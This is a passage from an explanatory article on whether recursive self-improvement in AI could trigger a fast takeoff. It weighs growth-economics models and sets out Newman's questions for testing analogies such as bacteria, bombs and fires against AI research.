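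Growth economics doesn't support either of them by default. The research equation used to study the software loop comes from the tradition Hanson recommends, and it allows both acceleration and a slowdown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* likewise uses a series of models, only some of which lead to an explosion, and explains which data would tell them apart. According to METR (2026), two of its researchers wrote the paper with seven other economists because METR needs to know whether AI progress will accelerate. A tested abstraction can therefore show which data to collect, but researchers still need the data to answer that question.

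### Questions to ask about a comparison

Before using a comparison to support a claim about AI, it helps to answer these questions:

- **What is growing?** Bacteria in a dish may be a good comparison for the number of copies of a model, but they say little about how capable each copy can become.
- **What runs short first?** It matters whether the process can get more of that input or manage with less. For AI, Newman suggests watching how far the best models still depend on data from people, and whether they become cheaper or more expensive to run.
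- **How long does a cycle take?** A comparison with a bomb supports a claim about speed only if the slowest necessary step in AI research can become very short.
- **How much does one gain help with the next?** Newman suggests comparing the pace of improvement with the growth in research spending. If progress continues only because spending keeps growing exponentially, that is evidence against a takeoff.
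- **Who does the work?** In 2023, Newman thought AI did only routine coding and helped prepare some training data. He said it would be an important sign if AI began to optimise training algorithms, which AlphaEvolve has since done on a small scale. He considered this kind of work necessary for a takeoff but not sufficient.
- **How can anyone tell whether a change is an improvement?** Fires and neutrons need no such test, and Go has a perfect one. Many parts of AI research have only slow or unreliable tests.
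- **Where does serious harm begin?** A cap is reassuring only if it is below that level, or if people would have enough time to respond before AI reached it.
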